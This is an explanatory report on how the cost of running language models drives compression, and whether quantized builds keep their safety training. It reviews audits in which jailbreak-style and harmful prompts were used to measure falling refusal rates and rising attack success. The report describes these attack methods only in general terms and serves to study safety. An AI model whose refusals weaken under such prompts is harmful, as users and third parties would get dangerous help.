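# Inference cost pressure and the safety of distilled and quantized models

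## What it costs to run a language model and how the cost is cut

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a short word or fragment of a word) at a time. It computes these predictions using billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets during training. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Every request takes time on expensive chips for as long as the model is in use, so developers and users look for ways to make models cheaper to run. They store the weights in fewer bits (quantization), remove some of the weights (pruning), train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), or shorten the text that a model writes before it answers. All of these methods can change how the model behaves, so if a developer tests one version for safety and customers use another, the test results may not apply.

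Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once and spreads over all later customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that inference costs can't be spread this way, because every use of the model adds to them. The two costs are now similar in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI infers from press reports that inference cost about $2.7 billion and training $4.1 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion. On these figures, inference used up 60% of revenue. Halving the cost per request would raise such a company's gross margin from 40% to 70%, which largely explains the effort put into compression.

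### What a token costs

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires a full pass through the model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that prefill consists of large multiplications that keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, so its speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During decode, the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the chip fetches a huge number of weights from memory for every token, using each weight only briefly.

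Providers reduce this by decoding many users' requests together in a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the shared fetch to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. A larger batch reduces each user's share of the fetch, until arithmetic becomes the slower part.

A short formula from Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, captures the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts:

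time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b is the number of requests in the batch. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time equals the longer of the two. Dividing it by b gives the chip time per token.

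Take a model with 70 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight it occupies 140 GB, and *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) notes that the processor must read the entire 140 GB to produce a single token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two of them merely to fit. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight the same model takes 35 GB and fits on one chip with room to spare. The H100 fetches 3,350 GB per second, and Erdil assumes a rental price of $2 an hour. The rest is division:

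| Bits per weight | Size of weights | H100s needed to hold them | Chip time to read them once | Cost per million tokens, one user at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 | 42 ms | about $23 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1 | 21 ms | about $12 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 10 ms | about $6 |

The last column shows the worst case, in which no other requests share each read of the weights from memory. An H100 does roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts the break-even batch for 16-bit weights at about 300 requests. At that batch size, the formula gives a cost of about 8 cents per million tokens. Real prices fall between that and the worst case. For example, Erdil cites a provider that charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B in 2024 while delivering about 150 tokens per second to each user.

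The formula also shows who benefits from each saving. The bytes per weight, p, appear only in the memory term. Someone who runs a model alone on a personal machine has a batch of one, so they get nearly the full fourfold saving from going from 16 bits per weight to 4. A large provider with full batches is already limited by arithmetic, so smaller weights do little for its cost per token unless the chip also calculates in fewer bits. Smaller weights still save on chips and free memory for other uses. The number of weights, N, appears in both terms, so a model with fewer weights is cheaper for everyone.

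These calculations give a minimum time, and real systems take longer. Erdil models Llama 3 70B spread over many H100s, where the theoretical top speed is 234 tokens per second on 26 chips, and concludes that at scale the delay in passing messages between chips limits inference more than memory bandwidth does. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user at a time, on four Nvidia chips with bandwidths from 300 to 3,350 GB per second. The more bandwidth a chip had, the more its tokens cost, which is the opposite of what we would expect if bandwidth alone determined the cost.

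A model also keeps a key-value cache in memory alongside its weights, a record of every token so far. The chip rereads this cache at every step, and batching does not help because each user's request has its own. For Llama 3 70B, with its 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer (the components whose output the cache stores), the standard size formula gives about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore adds about 33 GB, almost as much as the whole model at 4 bits. Older designs need larger caches. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-weight CodeLlama model whose cache takes 50 GB at that length, against 14 GB for the weights.

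Lengths like these were rare until reasoning models made them common. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working in a reasoning trace, which the user may never see. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes reasoning workloads as pushing requests from thousands of tokens towards a hundred thousand or even a million. The customer pays for all of these tokens. The cost of an answer therefore depends on the size of the model, the bytes moved through memory for each token, and the number of tokens the model writes. Every compression method aims to reduce at least one of these.

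### Four ways to cut the bill

Quantization reduces the bytes per weight by rounding. A 4-bit copy replaces each weight with the nearest of sixteen permitted values, the most that four bits can distinguish. The method usually divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. For example, if the weights in one group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, steps of 0.1 cover that range, and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. If the group also contains a single stray weight of 4.0, the steps have to widen to more than 0.5, and 0.237 rounds to zero. Much of the work on quantization aims to limit this kind of error. Many methods run a small set of texts, the sample data, through the model to see which weights matter most, then round those most carefully. Engineers can round a finished model, which takes hours rather than months, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights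 adapt to it. They can also round the model's intermediate results and the key-value cache. Each combination of method, bit width and sample data yields a different compressed copy, or build, of the same original.

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the methods into unstructured, semi-structured and structured pruning. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model. It can target weights precisely, but a zero takes up as much space as any other number unless the file format and the chip can skip it, so a model with half of its 70 billion weights at zero may still occupy 140 GB. Semi-structured pruning zeros weights in a regular pattern that some chips can exploit, such as two in every four neighbouring weights. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as layers, and leaves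 an ordinary smaller model that runs faster on any hardware. It is less precise, though, and developers often retrain the model afterwards to recover lost ability, as *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. That output can be plain text or the full set of probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, usually smoothed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) takes the smoothed probabilities as standard. Probabilities carry more information than text. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a text shows the student only "Canberra", while the probabilities might also show that the teacher gave Sydney a 5% chance. For reasoning models, the training text is the teacher's reasoning traces. A student with 8 billion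 weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, about a ninth of the size of its 70-billion-weight teacher. Unlike quantization and pruning, which start from the original model's weights and damage them a little, distillation can produce a student that has none of the teacher's weights and has learned from it only through the training examples.

Shorter reasoning lowers cost by reducing the number of tokens, while the price per token stays the same. At $10 per million tokens, a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents and one of 4,000 costs 4 cents. A user can choose a lower effort setting, or an operator can impose a reasoning budget, which is a limit or target for the trace's length. Neither changes the model's weights. Developers can also train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI.

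A developer may combine these methods by distilling a student, quantizing it and then running it on a small inference budget. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns that the order matters, because each step changes the model that the next one works on. This complicates any claim about how "compression" affects safety, since the model on a customer's phone may have gone through several rounds of it.

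### How researchers measure safety

Safety covers a great deal, and most of the experiments on compressed models measure a handful of narrower properties.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a model declines 92 of 100 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making a pipe bomb, its refusal rate is 92%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get a harmful answer. An adversarial request presents a harmful one in a form meant to get past the model's training, such as a story in which a character explains how to make the bomb. If 30 of 200 such requests produce real instructions, the attack success rate is 15%.

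Refusal rate and attack success rate need to be read together for compressed models, because one can change without the other. A badly damaged model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so its refusal rate falls while its attack success rate stays the same. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that this useless model had become dangerous, while someone who looked only at successful attacks might call it safe.

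Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. A common example is a programmer who asks how to kill a process, meaning how to stop a program. A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless we also know how the same model handles harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

Robustness is the degree to which good behaviour survives changes to the input. A model that declines the bomb request in plain English is robust in this respect if it also declines the request in Welsh, with spelling mistakes and as part of a role-play. A test that used only plain English would give the model the same score whether or not it declined these other versions.

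Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, either stated in words or computed from its probabilities, matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and about 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident, and a user who relies on its confidence to decide when to check an answer will check too rarely.

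To show the effect of compression, all of these measures have to be compared with the original model's results. For example, if a quantized model refuses 85% of prompts and the original refuses 93% of the same prompts, the refusal rate has fallen by 8 percentage points. Researchers also have to decide which answers count as refusals and which as harmful. With thousands of answers to label, they commonly use a judge model, another language model that sorts the answers into categories, and its mistakes affect the result.

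### How fast prices fall

The price of a given quality of answer has fallen at a pace with few precedents. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's largest study of this decline. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of several benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), uses data since 2023 from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

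Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors push the price down.

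*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimates a slower decline in cost. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, then estimates how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The main sample consists of models on the cost-performance frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on both price and score. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly 12-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, which the paper summarizes as 5 to 10 times a year. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is wide, from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year.

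Gundlach and colleagues also try to explain the fall in price. Anyone may download and run open-weight models, so hosts compete hard to serve them and have little room for a markup. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper every year, and dividing that out leaves roughly a 3-fold annual gain, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. They note in a footnote that this could include better training data, distillation, and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

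The token counts and scores came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, while the prices came from whichever host was cheapest. That host may not have been serving the same build that Epoch tested, which matters for safety.

Token use has fallen too. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million. The cost fell only about 3-fold because each token of the newer model was more expensive. The comparison shows that better training can shorten reasoning, but because it involves two different models rather than an original and its compressed copy, it doesn't show what happens when someone cuts a given model's token budget.

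Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall in prices after matching 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and tracking the whole market rather than only the cheapest models. List prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average posted price rose slightly over that period, and the entire decline came from better models entering at similar prices. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but the per-task figures cannot test a 13-fold estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind it. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months sees the steep fall that Roodman and Bye describe, while one who stays with the same model sees little change in price.

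The pressure to economise has persisted even as tokens have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models are larger and produce longer reasoning.

These numbers reflect better training, better hardware, thinner profit margins and compression together. None of the studies separates out the share due to quantization or pruning, so the numbers can't be used to measure the effect of compression. They do show that a model's price has to keep falling for the model to stay competitive at its level of performance. Compression is one of the quicker ways to lower the price, since a developer can quantize a finished model without training a new one.

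### The argument from cost to safety

The worry about safety that grows out of this price race can be set out as an argument with four premises. What follows is a reconstruction, with the steps made explicit:

1. Buyers reward performance per dollar.
2. Compression is a main way to supply it.
3. Compression can change a model's safety while its benchmark scores hold.
4. Nobody between the developer and the user checks for the difference or pays for it.

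The conclusion is that the models people use are less safe than the models that were evaluated.

Research on the economics of language models almost takes the first premise for granted. Gundlach and colleagues restrict their main sample to the cost-performance frontier because, they argue, users who optimise economically will typically choose the cheapest model at a given performance. This is an assumption about buyers, and surveys of how they choose models could overturn it. The arithmetic of the 70-billion-weight model supports the second premise, but it favours quantization most strongly for people who run models alone. A large provider might gain more from a distilled student or a shorter trace.

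Most of the experimental work bears on the third premise. Results on abilities other than safety give some reason to take it seriously. *UniComp* (2026) reports that one pruned 8-billion-weight model kept 84% of its original's performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning, and Epoch AI remarks that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall while doing disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a knowledge test can miss a collapse in reasoning, it could presumably miss a change in refusals. Whether refusals do change has to be tested separately.

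The fourth premise is about institutions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compress them and offer the result to others, but the developer's safety tests covered only the builds it had. By contrast, a company that serves its own model through its own website can test the exact build customers get, and it risks its reputation if that build misbehaves. The premise may therefore hold for only part of the market.

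Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the third premise is that safety can change and the conclusion is that it gets worse. For the conclusion to follow, the changes would have to be mostly harmful, be large enough to matter, and appear in the builds people use, rather than in settings that researchers tried because they were extreme, such as a 2-bit model that nobody runs. A popular 4-bit build that refuses a few percentage points less often than its original might be dangerous if it has enough users.

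## Whether quantized models still refuse harmful requests

A quantized model differs from its original only through rounding error, so any difference in how many harmful prompts the two refuse should come from the rounding. Several groups have run this comparison since 2024. Some found almost no change, while one audit found 4-bit builds that had lost most of their refusals. The results vary by format as well as by model.

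### How the formats round

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the largest absolute value in a group of neighbouring weights by 7, the highest whole number that a signed 4-bit integer can hold. For the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04, this gives a scale, or step size, of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The method then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
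|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.04 |

The file stores the four integers and one copy of the scale, and the software multiplies each integer by the scale when the model runs. This restores the largest weight exactly, but the smallest becomes zero. If all four inputs equal 1, the original weights add up to −0.21 and the restored ones to −0.30.

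In practice, groups are larger than four weights, and 128 is a common size. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Smaller groups represent the weights more accurately but need more scales. The space taken by scales is one reason a "4-bit" build usually takes up slightly more than 4 bits per weight.

GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors so far. It uses sample data to find which inputs tend to rise and fall together. In the example, rounding the third weight from 0.33 to 0.3 loses 0.03. If the third and fourth inputs usually move together, GPTQ can add the missing 0.03 to the fourth weight, raising it from 0.04 to 0.07, so that it rounds to 0.1 instead of zero. The two weights then add up to 0.4, which is closer to the original 0.37 than the 0.3 that plain rounding gives.

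AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses sample data to find the weights that multiply large inputs, because errors in those weights change the output most. If the fourth input is typically ten times as large as the others, rounding its weight from 0.04 to 0 changes the output as much as an error of 0.4 in another weight. AWQ might double the weight to 0.08 before rounding, so that it becomes 0.1, and halve the matching input when the model runs. The weight then acts as 0.05, which reduces its error from 0.04 to 0.01.

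GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, an open-source program widely used to run models locally. The name of a GGUF build describes how it was quantized. In Q4_K_M, "Q4" means that most weights take 4 bits, and "K" means that the weights are packed into small blocks, each with its own scale. "M" stands for a medium mixture, which keeps more bits for some of the more sensitive parts of the model. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from an independent research programme on running models locally, puts Q4_K_M at about 4.85 bits per weight, against about 4 for AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF methods range from Q8_0 at 8 bits down to Q2_K at about 2.5. They don't need sample data, although whoever makes the build can supply some.

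These methods try to keep the weights, or the values computed from them, close to the original during rounding, usually using ordinary text as sample data. None of them measures refusals in the process. A quantized model could therefore closely match the original on ordinary text but differ more on requests for help with a crime.

### Kadadekar's audit

People who deploy quantized models often check first whether a build still writes good answers, and test its safety later or not at all. Sahil Kadadekar, who runs the Banterhearts programme, tested whether that shortcut works in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), which compared 51 combinations of model and format. They cover six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights: two Llama 3.2 models, two Qwen2.5 models, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Forty of the combinations are GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision, five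 are AWQ builds and six are GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 served as baselines, leaving 45 compressed builds.

Kadadekar tested each build for quality and safety. The quality tests included summarising, answering questions and writing code. Kadadekar scored the results with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and with a measure of coherence. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness and social bias. To test refusal, Kadadekar gave most builds 220 harmful prompts. These were plain requests from a standard set called AdvBench and adversarial requests, or jailbreaks.

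A build counts as "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. It is "near-hidden-danger" if its quality falls by up to 5 points and its refusal rate still falls by at least 10. These builds would pass a quality check, whereas anyone who tried the model would notice if its quality had collapsed along with its refusals.

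Nine builds met the first definition and one met the second. Kadadekar's rule counts refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Banterhearts also reports counts from a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which read the answers. The last column is based on the judge model's counts, with a dash for the two builds that are blank in the judge table.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate, by phrases | Change in refusal rate, by judge model |
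|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
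| Mistral 7B (near) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

In the first row, the original Llama 3.2 1B refused 206 of the 220 harmful prompts by the phrase count, or 93.6%. The GPTQ build refused 56, or 25.5%, a drop of 68.2 points. Its BERTScore went up, so it passes the quality check but fails the refusal check, which makes it a hidden-danger build. By the judge model's count, the refusal rate fell less, from 100% to 55.7%, but the build still failed to refuse 44% of the prompts. The two counts differ partly because the wording of refusals changed. The most common opening went from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that", and the refusals became longer and more varied, so a search for about fifteen stock phrases missed many of them.

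The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four, all Qwen2.5 models, also refused fewer harmful requests than the unquantized models. The two smaller ones also lost 13 to 14 points of BERTScore, so a quality check would have flagged them.

The GGUF builds did much better. Across all 22 compressed builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, refusal rates as scored by the judge model changed by at most 2.7 points in either direction. The largest change at Q4_K_M was an increase, from 70.0% to 72.7% in Phi-2. By the phrase count, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 76.4% to 66.4% at Q4_K_M, but the judge model scored both versions at 100%. The largest change by the judge model's count was 8 points at Q3_K_S, 16 at Q2_K, 51 among the GPTQ builds and 57 among the AWQ builds. If the rule used the judge counts in the table's last column, none of the three GGUF builds listed there would reach the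 10-point threshold, so the evidence for hidden danger comes mainly from AWQ and GPTQ.

Kadadekar also asked whether quality scores track safety scores more generally. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some of the six models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated measures would show such a mix across six models about 97% of the time by chance. But a quality score unrelated to safety would also be useless as a safety check, so quality scores still shouldn't be relied on for that purpose.

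#### A cheaper screen

Since refusals changed their wording in the damaged builds, Kadadekar turned those changes into a screening index, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It compares a build's refusals with the original's on four features: the share that begin with the model's most common opening, the share whose opening is unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. The formula is a weighted sum:

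index = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Each f is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled from 0 to 1 across all the builds. Each w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43, and Kadadekar treats scores of 0.40 or higher as high risk.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group and flagged all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger builds for full safety tests. Because there were only ten such builds, the 95% interval for that detection rate extends down to 72%. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, identified nine of the ten. The weights come from the same 45 builds. The index did equally well when Kadadekar recalculated the weights with one build left out at a time, but the features and cutoff stayed the same. Kadadekar says that anyone using the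 index on other models should recalibrate it. The work it saves is also limited because a tester must collect a build's answers to harmful prompts before calculating it.

None of the four tests Kadadekar ran on the models' internals could separate the dangerous builds from the others. One of these tests compared the internal direction associated with refusal before and after rounding.

#### How far to trust it

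One person ran the audit using default settings for AWQ and GPTQ, and the largest model has 7.6 billion weights. All the prompts are single-turn and in English, and no human checked the labels. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, so the big falls are unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. Phrase counts deserve much less trust. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier synthesis from the same programme, found that agreement between phrase counts and judge models on AdvBench was barely better than chance.

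Banterhearts calculates that, at its sample size, the refusal test can reliably detect only changes of 18.3 points or more. The changes for the two Mistral builds, AWQ and GPTQ, were smaller than that. The baseline for the two 7B models was an 8-bit file rather than the full-precision original.

The biggest problem is the rise in quality scores, because rounding a model's weights to 4 bits should not make it much better at summarising. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, ROUGE-L rose by 27 points and BERTScore also rose. Banterhearts suggests that a model which complies writes longer and more fluent text than one which refuses. But the quality scores came from ordinary tasks, so this would explain the rise only if the original model had been refusing those too. The comparison between formats also changed the software, since the GGUF builds ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the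 Transformers library. Some of the lost refusals may therefore have nothing to do with AWQ or GPTQ.

### Audits that found smaller or mixed effects

Most earlier work found less cause for concern. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Abbas, Zia and Windridge, in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), say that study found moderate quantization largely benign. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) studied how random changes to a prompt can defeat a model's safety training. It found that models with 8-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results stayed as safe as their originals, while 4-bit weights tended to make them less safe, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Model size had a larger effect than quantization.

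Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared methods more broadly in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025). They made 66 quantized variants of four models, using four methods that round a finished model and two that involve training. They ran four safety benchmarks, including a new one with 1,067 questions, and had people label 4,268 answers. Both kinds of method could make a model less safe, and no method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, bit widths and models. AWQ was among the methods that did well at 4 bits, which is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's results.

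Kharinaev and colleagues also found that the two training-based methods did worse on safety. *Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair quantized models, reports the opposite, with larger declines when the rounding happens after training, though every technique it tested reduced safety. Together, the two papers don't support a general rule about which family of methods is safer.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Kadadekar. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000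 answers from 161 configurations.

In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit AWQ build had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the weakest of the nine before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

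They found that temperature posed a larger risk. Raising it made vulnerable models' decisions unstable, so the same prompt could get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Their measure of this instability reached 53% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate hardly changed. The combined effect of 4-bit quantization and high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

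This instability also makes quantization harder to study. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly tested four full-precision models on 876 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the model switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. If a model and its quantized copy were each run once at a high temperature, many answers would differ, and much of that difference would have appeared without quantization. Kadadekar avoided this by running every build at temperature 0.

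Prasad and Pal measured successful attacks, while Kadadekar mostly measured refusals. This could explain part of the disagreement, since a damaged model can stop refusing without producing anything harmful. But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) counts safe answers directly and also finds small changes. On the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, Gemma 7B gave safe answers 92.9% of the time at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell slightly, from 83.3% at full precision to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. Its full-precision score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the AWQ result may be noise.

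### What human labels add

Abbas and colleagues paid the closest attention to how researchers count refusals. They tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on the 520 AdvBench prompts, using two quantization formats built into the Transformers library. One rounds weights to 8 bits. The other, NF4, rounds them to sixteen 4-bit values that are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The original and quantized models ran in the same library, which avoids the software problem that complicates Kadadekar's comparison.

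Abbas and colleagues checked their automatic refusal counters against 100 answers that two people had labelled. The first counter, which searched the start of each answer for set phrases, caught only a third of the refusals. It missed refusals from one family of models that wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and refusals from other models that came after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included 20 answers with these problems, but the counter caught only 60% of the refusals among the other 80.

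With a better counter, the refusal rate at 4 bits fell by 4.7 points on average. After correction with the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, from 63.6% to 60.0%. Harmful answers rose by 2.6 points, and answers that were neither refusals nor harmful made up the remaining point. The phrase counter therefore correctly showed a fall in refusals but overstated its size, as it did for Kadadekar's worst builds.

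The correction assumes that the share of harmful answers within each category assigned by the automatic counters is the same at 4 bits as at 16. A share 2.6 percentage points lower at 4 bits would eliminate the estimated rise in harmful answers, and a share 2.6 points higher would double it. The labelled sample is too small to rule out either difference.

The change in refusal rate varied widely between models. SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 18.5 percentage points, and the model switched between refusing and not refusing, in either direction, on 28% of prompts. Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal rate fell by 0.8 points. Four of the eight models refused significantly less often at 4 bits, and none refused significantly more often. At 8 bits, the models refused slightly more often on average.

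Over-refusal barely changed on average, rising from 18.6% to 19.1% of harmless prompts, but some individual models changed much more. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 0.5B's over-refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 1.5B's fell by 15.2. Quantization made the 0.5B model less useful and hardly any safer, since its refusals of harmful prompts rose by only 1 point.

### Larger models and newer formats

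Almost all of these figures come from small models. Kadadekar warns against reading the audit as evidence about models with 13 or 70 billion weights, and the models Abbas and colleagues tested are even smaller. Large models might tolerate rounding better, but the results above don't establish that.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models of up to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They rounded only the key-value cache, not the weights, and found no bit width that was safe for every model. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. With one 8-bit cache format in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, 30.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's decisions flipped. This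 matters particularly for large providers, because they can shrink the cache without publishing a new build.

The audits of weights also leave out newer 4-bit floating-point formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4. Recent data-centre chips can calculate directly in these formats, which therefore save the most money for a provider with full batches. Kadadekar, Prasad and Pal, and Abbas and colleagues all tested formats that mainly save memory, so their results apply best to people who run small models on their own machines and provide little evidence about a large company's servers.

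### Where the audits agree and conflict

Audits fairly consistently find that quantizing weights to 8 bits changes refusal only slightly on average, sometimes in the safer direction. They also find that rounding to 4 bits leaves some models almost unchanged but makes others refuse much less often, so an average over models is a poor guide to any one of them. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which compares quantization with random changes to the weights, also describes the reported effects as differing in sign between models and methods.

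They conflict most sharply over AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits:

| Audit | 4-bit format | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | AWQ, GPTQ | 6, with 1 to 8 billion weights | Refusals fall by 12 to 68 points (phrase count) |
| Kadadekar | Q4_K_M | The same 6 | Refusals change by less than 3 points (judge model) |
| Prasad and Pal | AWQ | 9 | Attack success is the same or lower in 7, and nearly doubles in the weakest |
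| *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | AWQ, GPTQ | Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers change by between +0.7 and −4.6 points |
| Abbas and colleagues | NF4 | 8, with under 2 billion weights | Refusals fall by 3.6 points on average (corrected with human labels) |

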